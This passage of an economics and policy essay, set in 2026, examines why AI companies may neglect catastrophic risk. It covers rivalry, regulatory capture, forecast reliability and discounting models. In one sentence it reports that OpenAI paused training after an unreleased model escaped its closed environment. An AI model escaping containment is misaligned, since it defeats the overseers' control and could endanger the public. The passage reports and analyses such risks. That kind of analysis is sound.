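The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own wait will be only 14 days. The rivalry view predicts such a gap between the wait a company recommends and the one it adopts, since a company should accept a short wait alone but a longer one only if its competitors wait too. But The Straits Times also mentions pressure from investors, and Anthropic had listed its shares that same month, so short horizons may account for some of the gap. Recommending a long wait is also easier than adopting one. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and says the period may grow.

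The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants companies to stop altogether, finds Anthropic's offer absurdly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the offer to slowing to 85. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of models remain once AI can fully improve itself. Waiting 14 days for each would add twelve weeks in all.

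OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin reports that the limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and that a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. They argue that companies need shared rules so that cautious developers aren't left behind.

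They do not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without enforcement, each company would still be tempted to cut safety, like the team that lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.9. The leading companies had already signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but no new law had followed by early December, according to VandeHei and Allen.

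### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump and formerly the White House official responsible for AI, thinks these proposals serve the companies that make them. When Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown in September, Sacks told them to go ahead, writing that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the two of them to agree not to build it. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks opposed exempting them from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, saying the exemption would be "so you can form a cartel". He also rejected a government approval process, arguing that product liability and market pressure already discipline AI companies.

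After the November essay, Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. He sees audits and risk assessments as fixed costs that a large company with a single family of models can absorb, but that would be unworkable for the many small, custom models that businesses use. VandeHei and Allen add that AI safety advocates have long warned about smaller models too, especially those that people can download and alter.

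Sacks is right that fixed costs burden small companies more, but a law confined to the most advanced models would spare most small developers. His suggestion that the two companies agree to stop is less convincing, because other developers could continue and antitrust law might prevent such an agreement.

Liability addresses external costs by making a company pay for the harm it does to others. From 9 December 2026, the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so a victim will not have to prove that the maker was careless. This may work well for ordinary damage. But a company cannot pay more than it has, so liability alone gives it too little reason to prevent a catastrophe whose damages would far exceed its assets.

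### Rivalry as an excuse

A company that wanted to go ahead anyway would have a strong incentive to blame its competitors, and outsiders cannot observe what it would have done without them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and he questions whether the industry should regulate itself. A slowdown could protect Anthropic's lead.

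The companies have also shown that they can slow down alone. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its safeguards against misuse. According to Constantin, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped from the closed environment where it was running. OpenAI itself dates a pause to September and says it came "at a real competitive cost". Rivalry evidently puts a company that slows down at a disadvantage but does not prevent it from slowing down. A company that says it cannot stop alone may mean that it is unwilling to accept that disadvantage.

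Fear of falling behind rivals is an especially poor reason for leaving out inexpensive precautions. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. They thought these commitments would cost relatively little.

However, a company that used rivalry as an excuse should not want rules that also bind its rivals, because they would remove the excuse. After version 3.0, Williams and Freund argued that Anthropic's own reasoning required it to press harder for regulation. Amodei has since proposed a law under which the government could block Anthropic's models as well as its competitors'. If the compulsory wait applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own wait does, it would delay the leading company most. His proposal is some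 evidence that he means what he says about competitors, though supporting a law that may never pass is much easier than obeying one.

Competition can even make companies more careful. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. By early 2026, eleven other companies had followed Anthropic in adopting safety frameworks, OpenAI and Google DeepMind within months. This kind of competition works best for precautions that are visible and affordable. Anthropic's experience with the pause suggests that it works less well for precautions that could make a company fall behind its competitors.

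### Predictions that separate rivalry from short horizons

If rivalry is the main obstacle, binding rules on every developer should change what companies do even if executives' pay and beliefs stay the same. Longer horizons at one company should change little while its competitors carry on as before. If short horizons are the main obstacle, a company should act differently even when its competitors don't, provided its executives must wait ten years to sell their shares and would lose them after a serious accident.

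A change in behaviour after new rules would not by itself show whether short horizons or rivalry and costs borne by others had been the main obstacle. A fine or compulsory insurance premium due this year would influence even a short-sighted manager, and it would also make the company pay for harm to other people. Conditional promises, in which a company agrees to slow down if its competitors do, offer a better test. A company that keeps going only because of rivalry should slow down without any fine once it can verify that its competitors have done so. A company that cares mainly about this quarter's sales would still have a reason to continue, because slowing down would lose it some of those sales.

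If this view is right, companies should also be more cautious the further ahead they are. Anthropic's six-week delay fits this prediction, since Karpf judged Anthropic to be ahead. OpenAI's pause fits less well, because Karpf thought OpenAI was losing to Anthropic, but the pause followed an alarming incident that might have stopped any company for a while.

If developers neglect dangers because others bear the costs, making them pay for more of the harm they cause should make them more careful, even if they have no competitors. If a company with a secure lead neglected dangers to the public until it had to insure against them, rivalry would be a poor explanation for that neglect.

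Governments can be in the same position as companies. An American law would not bind Chinese developers, and Amodei gives the danger of authoritarian states building AI first as a reason not to stop. If he is right about how governments reason, longer terms for legislators would do little to produce strict limits at home. Legislators would be more likely to accept such limits if they could verify that rival countries were keeping to similar ones.

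## The view that long-range AI forecasts deserve little weight, and the forecasts' record

Sceptics doubt that the forecasts should have changed more decisions than they did. People who blame short horizons and people who blame rivalry both believe they should have. If the forecasts are little better than guesses, an executive who sets them aside is using good judgment, and she would do the same even if her bonus were tied to results in 2036 and she had no competitors.

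The sceptical case combines three claims: the probabilities have no sound basis, the forecasts don't help anyone decide what to do, and effort is better spent on general resilience. A person can accept one and reject the others. A well-founded forecast may be useless for choosing between policies, and a country may need more resilience however good its forecasts are.

### Probabilities without a track record

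AGI has not arrived, so nobody can check who predicted its arrival well. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2015 analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts, or from older predictions that had already failed. They add that a forecaster who does well on precise, short-range questions, such as whether AI will score above 90% on a certain test by next year, may do badly on vague questions about the distant future. AI researchers have no special skill in forecasting, and superforecasters, the people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, seldom know much about AI. There is no evidence on which group's forecasts should get more weight.

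The forecasts also change easily. In the large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines able to outperform humans at every task was 2047, down from 2060 a year before. Different wording of the same question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

Formal models depend on judgment too, because someone has to choose the inputs. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives a simple formula for when AI will be able to replace a company's software engineers. It starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers' work. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 in August 2026, a gain of 1 over working without AI. He assumed that the gain doubles every five months and that AI could replace the engineers once uplift reached 20, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

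Kokotajlo chose a starting uplift of 2 after weighing very different measurements. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, found between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought these figures too low because developers who found AI useful were less likely to take part. If the other inputs stay the same, the forecast date is September 2027 with a starting uplift of 4 and spring 2030 with 1.04. The forecasters combine several methods and publish wide ranges. Lifland, for example, gave an 80% chance that the date would fall between June 2027 and October 2070.

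Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, object to assigning probabilities to unprecedented events. Their position paper for AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit, accepts that AI poses long-term risks. But they argue that a probability from a poll of experts about something unprecedented reflects only opinion, not observed frequencies as with repeated coin tosses. If someone multiplies an expert's 1% chance of extinction by the number of people who might ever live, the result outweighs any present harm, however weak the basis for the 1%. They think this false precision draws money and attention away from the harm AI does today, and that it suits AI companies because a hypothetical extinction doesn't threaten their current business.

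This objection is strongest against arguments that count unborn generations, but many AI risk forecasts don't depend on counting them. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 1% probability that by 2050 AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, even if AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. That amounts to about 8 million expected deaths, without counting future people. Loi and colleagues also rely on subjective judgments for which no one has observed frequencies. They consider a path from human rights violations through democratic erosion to the collapse of civilisation about as plausible as one through misaligned AI.

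More discussion has done little to resolve disagreement over the forecasts. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments about AI risk in interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. People who disagreed about existential risk differed mainly over what would happen next and what would cause it, and rarely over current facts. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the dangers are manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, agree on the present state of the technology. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

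Decision-makers therefore have good reason to distrust any single probability. But acting as though the risk were zero also relies on a forecast, and that forecast has no better record.

### Forecasts that leave the choice open

A forecast can be correct without helping people decide what to do. Sarma and colleagues point out that people who agree on a forecast may still differ in their aims, their options and the risks they are willing to take. For example, when Lifland and colleagues concluded in November 2026 that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, they called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A minister who fears that China will build such a system first could accept the same date and decide to speed up development, while an investor could accept it and buy shares.

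A minister choosing between policies needs a conditional forecast, such as how much the probability of a catastrophe would fall if companies waited 90 days between models. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers don't yet know how well these systems do on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Conditional forecasts are harder to score because nobody sees what would have happened if the election had gone the other way.

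Loi and colleagues similarly object that many discussions treat AGI's arrival as a given to which policy must adapt, although policy helps determine whether and when it arrives. Forecasts can also change the outcome. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target, because manufacturers expected to fall behind if they missed it. Widespread belief in AGI by 2027 could prompt investment that brings it closer or regulation that delays it.

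The AI Futures Project's dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't show how much safer another path would be. The Forecasting Research Institute went further by asking for separate probabilities depending on how capable AI is in 2030, but an official can't simply choose that capability. A date alone is still of some use because it helps people judge how long they have to prepare.

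### Preparing without a date

The most constructive sceptics want to rely less on predicting AI and more on being able to cope with it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects on society will depend more on how people and organisations change than on those abilities. AI may speed up the discovery of a drug, for example, while the clinical trials still take years. Two of them had compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Electricity produced no measurable productivity gains for decades after its introduction.

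Kapoor and colleagues call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI risks. A hospital that can run for a week without its computers is better protected against an attack by AI agents, whether it comes in 2027 or 2050. It is also better protected against ordinary criminals and power cuts, so the preparation is useful even if the forecast is wrong.

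Precautions that depend on a particular date can be wasteful. Sarma and colleagues note that early or badly designed regulation may favour large companies over start-ups, hold back defensive uses of AI and discourage research without anyone ever knowing what was lost. Because these harms are often diffuse and delayed, a politician who thinks only about the next election could underestimate the harm from too much caution as well as from too little.

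Planning for resilience still requires forecasts, however. A hospital has to decide whether to prepare for a week or three months without computers, and that depends on how long an outage it expects. Resilience also offers little protection against a disaster that leaves nobody able to recover, which is the danger Yampolskiy has in mind.

Kapoor and colleagues don't recommend ignoring forecasts. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they plan to test for it regularly. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. Lifland and colleagues, by contrast, expect AI to surpass the best human researchers within about a year. It should be much clearer by the end of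 2027 which group was right.

### How the forecasts have done

Many forecasts of what AI would be able to do by 2025 or 2026 can now be scored. Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of these forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that developments the leaders predicted within six months generally took six to 18 months.

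Some of his figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, which collects AI forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public. Todd joined the panel in August 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also scored the first part of the *AI 2027* scenario, which they had helped write.

| Forecast | Outcome | Scored by |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, on the panel: 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
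| Todd, on the panel: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 | Todd |
| Most forecasters: by the end of 2026, AI completes 80% of software tasks that take a person 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 | Todd |
| Most forecasters: 4% of work tasks assisted by AI at the end of 2025 | 5.7% | Todd |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |
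| *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified, another programming test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Lifland and Kokotajlo |
| *AI 2027*: the leading AI company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 | Lifland and Kokotajlo |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most, so most other forecasters missed by more. He gives two reasons for his errors. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Second, he had assumed that equal steps of progress add the same number of points to a test score, when they multiply it. A step that takes a score from 2% to 4% may take a score of 10% to 20%, but he had expected 12%.

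The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027.

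Forecasters did better on the economy. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. This fits Kapoor and colleagues' view that organisations change more slowly than the technology, but two years is too short to show how long the delay will last.

*AI 2027* is unusual because it mostly predicted faster progress than has occurred. By February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this to about 75% with data up to July, and the August update put it at 70–90%. At 75%, a development the scenario places two years ahead would take two years and eight months. Most of the scenario's descriptive predictions were on schedule, including that AI agents would impress people in demonstrations but prove unreliable in use.

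The forecasters graded their own predictions, and the result depends partly on how they combined them. In February, averaging by category gave 58–66%, while averaging every prediction separately gave 75%. The forecasters also found a mistake in a graph published with the scenario. AI's coding progress was at 66% of the pace shown on that graph but 104% of a typical pace from the model behind it.

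Even short-range forecasts can go out of date quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting on 14 January that, by the end of the year, the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. The best model at the time could do so for tasks of about five hours. By 5 March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for a newer model, and Cotra thought her forecast much too conservative. METR's estimate was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because it had few tasks that long.

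The AI Futures Project's dates have moved in both directions. In late 2025, Kokotajlo moved his expected date for AGI from around 2027 to around 2030, according to Sarma and colleagues. In April he brought his median for AI that can replace software engineers forward to mid-2028, and in August he brought it forward again, to November 2027.

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of that speedup had been below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's. They now think the model was wrong and are trying to work out why.

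A plan that depended on an exact year would have needed rewriting several times. Sarma and colleagues therefore put little trust in specific dates and much more in the overall shift towards earlier ones, which surveys, prediction markets and models have all shown over the past five years.

### Success on capabilities and forecasts of catastrophe

A forecast of catastrophe combines judgments about how capable AI will become, whether people will lose control of it or misuse it, and whether anyone will stop the damage in time. So far, forecasts have been scored almost entirely on AI's capabilities. For example, the grading of *AI 2027* covers events in 2025, but the scenario's rise from automated coding to superintelligence takes place in 2027.

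In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the same people forecast both AI progress and AI catastrophe. The median forecast for when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035 among superforecasters and 2030 among subject experts, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The institute later found that, across four questions about AI tests including this one, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 had been 0.38%, and the AI experts' 3%.

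The group that worried more about extinction had thus been less wrong about progress, though both groups expected it to be slower than it was. This doesn't make 3% the better estimate of extinction risk. An AI's Olympiad medal is a reason for a forecaster to raise a low estimate if she based it on slow progress, but much less of a reason if she based it on people keeping control of even very capable AI.

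The institute's 2026 panel gave 1% for 2050 if AI in 2030 is still an assistant, and 5% if AI matches the best humans by 2030. Better capability forecasts could help someone choose between these figures, but they would still leave much uncertain, including whether 5% is right if AI does match the best humans.

Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe by 2050 a probability of 0.1% and another gives it 10%. If none occurs, the first will have given the actual outcome 99.9% and the second 90%. Even after decades of waiting, that difference is too small to show who judged the danger better. Sceptics are right about this, and success in forecasting results on mathematics tests doesn't change it.

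AI companies have weaker grounds for dismissing forecasts of AI capability. Their leaders have made some of the more accurate ones, and the companies sign computing contracts that make sense only if AI becomes much more useful. A company can't reasonably rely on those forecasts when it orders chips and then call them too speculative when it plans its safety work. It can still doubt that capable AI will lead to disaster, but that doubt is about safety and has little to do with how far away the danger is.

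### Whether the risks are still long-range

For an AI company, the nearest forecasts are barely long-range any more. In December 2026, the end of 2027 is about a year away. A company that releases a model every two months will release six by then, and Anthropic's policy requires two to four risk reports over the same period. An executive who believes Lifland and colleagues should expect to deal with the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher herself, unless she plans to leave very soon. An executive who instead believes the experts whose median forecast for AGI is 2050 would expect about 140 releases before it arrives.

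Slow institutions have time to prepare but little reason to hurry if AGI is coming in 2050, and too little time if it is coming in 2027 or 2028. Sarma and colleagues observe that governments need years of legislative and administrative work to expand unemployment insurance, build retraining programmes and let workers carry benefits from job to job. If this work takes four years, a legislature that starts in January 2027 will finish in 2031, too late if AI automates most office work before 2028. With an expected date of 2050, it could start in 2046. Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready under the shortest timelines.

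Forecasters also expect the harm to come later than the capability. Even if AI matches the best humans by 2030, nine-tenths of the risk that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast up to 2100 comes after 2030. An executive may see superhuman AI arrive within her planning horizon while most of the risk falls outside it, even though she has to make the decisions that affect that risk now.

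### When an uncertain forecast should change a choice

Suppose a state-owned electricity company is deciding whether to build a backup control system. If AI agents disabled the main system, the backup would prevent $1 billion of damage to the company. Forecasters' estimates of the probability of such an attack in three years' time range from 2% to 20%. The example ignores discounting and any other use for the backup.

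If the backup costs $5 million, it is worth building at any probability above 0.5%. All the forecasters' estimates are higher than that, so the company can build it without deciding which forecaster is right. If the backup costs $50 million, the break-even probability is 5%, and the decision depends on which forecaster is right.

Suppose the company settles on a 10% chance of attack, the backup costs $50 million, and the company will know for certain in a year whether the attack is coming. Building now has an expected net benefit of $50 million, which is 10% of $1 billion minus the cost. If construction takes two years, the company should wait. It would then spend the $50 million only if the attack is coming, which raises the expected net benefit to $95 million. If construction takes three years, waiting would make the backup too late, so the company should start now even though it is 90%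 sure it will never need it.

An uncertain forecast should therefore change a choice when the precaution is a small burden compared with the loss it could prevent, or when waiting for better evidence would rule out a worthwhile option. It should have much less influence when the precaution is burdensome and people can still take it after the evidence improves. Sarma and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI policy. They want security measures to assume the shorter plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous ability would do far more harm than building test facilities too early. Job retraining, by contrast, can respond to unemployment as it appears, provided governments have already built the means to deliver it.

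The same arithmetic can mislead when the possible loss is large enough, because even a tiny probability then seems to justify any expense. Loi and colleagues are right to distrust that step. The electricity company has to consider how likely the backup is to work as well as how likely the attack is. If the agents that disabled the main system would also disable the backup nine times out of ten, the expected benefit falls from $100 million to $10 million, and the $50 million is better spent elsewhere.

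## How much discounting reduces the weight of a future catastrophe

The electricity company's calculation left out discounting. At a rate of 10% a year, discounting would reduce the weight of an attack three years away by a quarter, and the weight of the same attack thirty years away by 94%. The formula is:

present weight = probability × loss ÷ (1 + r)^t

The discount factor, 1/(1 + r)^t, is the share of a future loss that remains after discounting, where r is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years until the loss.

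| Discount rate | 5 years | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| 10% | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.06 |

Even at an annual discount rate of 10%, a loss five years away keeps most of its weight. Ordinary discounting is therefore a weak reason to ignore a catastrophe that might happen by 2031. The choice of rate matters much more for a loss thirty years away, which counts almost ten times as much at 2% as at 10%.

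### Where discount rates come from

A company usually discounts at its *cost of capital*, the yearly return that its lenders and shareholders require. If they could earn 10% elsewhere at similar risk, a project that returns 6% makes them worse off, so turning it down is not short-termist. But this rate suits projects about as risky as the rest of the business. A precaution against catastrophe is more like insurance. It is most valuable when everything else is going badly, and investors accept low returns on such assets. A finance department that applies the same 10% to safety work will therefore tend to undervalue it.

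To discount for society as a whole, economists often start from the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + σg, where r is the discount rate. The term ρ is the rate at which people discount benefits simply for coming later, including an allowance for the chance of dying first. The term g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and σ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. When σ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. If ρ is 1%, σ is 1 and g is 1.8%, the discount rate is 2.8%.

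The growth term is based on the assumption that people will be richer when the loss occurs. But survivors of a catastrophe might be poorer than people are today. In that case g would be negative, and a dollar of their losses could deserve more weight than a dollar lost today.

Individuals can be much more impatient than either rate suggests. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted at about 33% a year on average, compared with roughly 5% in models of whole economies. At 33%, a loss ten years away keeps 6% of its weight. The experimental estimates vary widely, and people seem less patient about health than about money.

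People also show *present bias*, or extra weight on whatever happens now. In the beta-delta model, a cost or benefit today counts in full, and one t years later is multiplied by β × δ^t. Here δ is the yearly discount factor, and β, a number below 1, reduces all future costs and benefits by the same proportion.

Suppose β is 0.7 and δ is 1, and a safety project costs $10 million and prevents $12 million of damage a year later. A manager who plans to start the project next year counts the cost as $7 million and the benefit as $8.4 million, so she approves it. When next year comes, she counts the cost as $10 million and the benefit still as $8.4 million, so she puts the project off, even without pressure from rivals or new information about the risk. Present bias can therefore explain why a company keeps postponing safety work, but not why it would prepare for 2031 and ignore 2056, because β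 reduces both by the same proportion.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that delaying a model costs a company $10 billion today and lowers the chance of a catastrophe in year 5 by one percentage point. The catastrophe would cost the company $1 trillion and society $100 trillion. Without discounting, the delay is worth $10 billion to the company, which equals its cost, and $1 trillion to society. Discounted at 10% a year, it is worth about $6.2 billion to the company and $621 billion to society. The company therefore releases the model without delay, although the delay would be worth about 62 times as much to society as it would cost the company.

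If the catastrophe came in year 30 instead, the delay would be worth about $0.57 billion to the company and $57 billion to society. Society would still benefit from the delay, even at a discount rate well above what the Ramsey rule usually gives.

Suppose the executive making the decision has a 20% chance of leaving each year and ignores any loss that comes after she leaves. She has a 33% chance of still being there in year 5, but only about a 1-in-800 chance of being there in year 30. She would therefore value the delay to her company at $2.0 billion if the catastrophe would come in year 5, and at about $0.7 million if it would come in year 30.

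| Reason the loss counts for less | Year 5 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting at 10% | Divides the weight by 1.6 | Divides it by 17 |
| The executive may have left | Divides it by 3 | Divides it by about 800 |
| Other people bear 99% of the loss | Divides it by 100 | Divides it by 100 |

In year 5, external costs reduce the weight the executive gives to the catastrophe far more than discounting or her likely departure does. If her company had to bear the whole loss, she would value the delay at $203 billion and choose it despite both. If her company still bore only its own share, she would only break even on the delay, even if she were certain to stay and did not discount at all.

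For a catastrophe in year 30, the executive's chance of leaving reduces the weight most. She would choose the delay only if she expected to stay for thirty years and the company bore the whole loss. With only the first change, she would count just the company's $0.57 billion, and with only the second, she would count just $71 million because she was likely to leave.

These results depend on the invented 20%. A founder with a 5% chance of leaving each year would have a 21% chance of still being in charge after thirty years. Discounting would then reduce the weight of the catastrophe more than the chance of departure would. The example also leaves out rivals, who might release an equally dangerous model anyway.

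### Extinction risk as a source of impatience

Growiec and Prettner argue that believing a catastrophe could happen can itself make people care less about the future. They assume a constant yearly chance, m, that a person dies of ordinary causes, and a constant yearly chance, M, that humanity dies out. To isolate the effect of these risks, they assume people have no other reason to discount. Someone's chance of being alive after t years is (1 − m)^t × (1 − M)^t, so a selfish person gives consumption in year t that weight. Her discount rate is roughly m + M, so she treats the two risks the same way.

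If people care about their descendants as much as themselves and births replace deaths, ordinary deaths drop out of the calculation, because the family stays the same size and someone will be there to enjoy the consumption. This leaves a weight of (1 − M)^t. Having children doesn't protect against extinction, so the extinction risk M stays in the discount rate however much people care about later generations. The same holds for a government that maximises the welfare of the whole population. A greater perceived risk of extinction therefore makes everyone more impatient, which weakens the incentive to invest in preventing it.

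This effect is small at the risk levels in current forecasts. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% over a decade works out to slightly more than 1% a year. In the example above, adding a 1% yearly chance of extinction would lower what the delay is worth to the company from $6.2 billion to $5.9 billion for a catastrophe in year 5.

The paradox also depends on how much a precaution reduces the risk, which the model leaves out. If every year of human survival is equally valuable, extinction would cut off about 1,000 expected years when M is 0.1%, but only about 100 when M is 1%. A precaution that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points for one year saves one expected year in the first case and a tenth of a year in the second, as the paradox implies. A precaution that removes all of one year's risk saves one expected year in both cases, so the paradox disappears. If the danger is brief, a higher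 risk gives people more reason to act, because the expected future after it is the same length whether the risk is high or low.

Growiec and Prettner make an exception for precautions that people believe will work, since people can approve such a precaution and lower their estimate of the risk at the same time. This exception is large because few people would pay for a precaution they didn't expect to work.

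### How much risk faster growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) weighs the benefits of AI against the risk of extinction. He supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year that people use it. In his model, people should keep using AI until a year of life is worth 10 years of average consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the annual risk. In the United States, a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000 a year, a ratio of about 6.

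The result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that each doubling adds the same amount of well-being, consumption has to grow 55-fold before the value of a year of life reaches 10. That takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. Economists often assume that extra consumption loses value faster, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 or more. With a coefficient of 2, people should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk has reached 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, growth divided by risk falls from 10 to 5, and people should never start.

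The discount rate does not affect these results. In this version of the model, all the growth and risk arrive at once, so discounting reduces the gains and losses by the same proportion.

Jones also calculates the largest one-time extinction risk worth taking for an AI that brings unlimited consumption immediately. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 and his usual discounting, the limit is 7.1%. It falls to 3.1% when he discounts the future less, because the future lost to extinction then counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the limit is 30.4% with the usual discounting and 91.2% with less. Less discounting raises the limit in this case because it gives more weight to the longer lives of many future generations.

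A longer planning horizon could therefore make the head of an AI company either more cautious or more willing to take risks, depending on what she expects AI to do for health. The 91.2% figure is an unreliable guide to policy because it comes from a discount rate so close to zero that benefits in the very distant future dominate the sum. Jones also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, an essay for non-economists, adds that option. It also allows the economy to grow without advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

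### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), takes the development of AI as given. Its rough calculation of how much to spend multiplies the effectiveness of spending by the size of the risk and the value of life. If spending 1% more lowers a 1% risk of extinction by 0.01% of its size, and the rest of a person's life is worth 180 years of consumption, society should spend about 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, of GDP on reducing the risk.

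Jones's full model assumes a 1% risk that arrives in ten years. Unlimited spending could halve that risk, and spending one year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This calculation gives no weight to future generations. Counting one future generation as large as the present population raises the best spending level to 29.5% of GDP. Doubling the initial risk to 2% instead raises it from 15.8% to 23.2%. Spending rises with risk here, contrary to what the paradox of doom would suggest, because the danger is temporary.

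Jones discounts at about 1% a year. The last column of this table shows the results of his equation with a 10% rate for the years before the danger arrives and his other baseline values unchanged.

| Years until the danger arrives | Best yearly spending, Jones's rate | Best yearly spending at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.9% of GDP | 9.5% of GDP |
| 10 | 15.8% | 6.6% |
| 20 | 10.2% | Nothing |

At Jones's discount rate, society spends less per year on a more distant danger, partly because it has more years to spend. Total spending is higher over twenty years than over ten. At a 10% discount rate, a danger five years away still justifies a very large effort, but one twenty years away justifies none. Discounting at a company's rate could therefore lead a government to ignore a danger it would otherwise treat as urgent.

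The exact percentages depend on guesses about how well spending works. Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, pointed to "huge uncertainty" about the inputs. Jones varied most of them at random in 10 million simulations. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mainly where the risk was very low or hard to reduce. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, also conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without relying on the value of the far future.

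### What interest rates show about investors' beliefs

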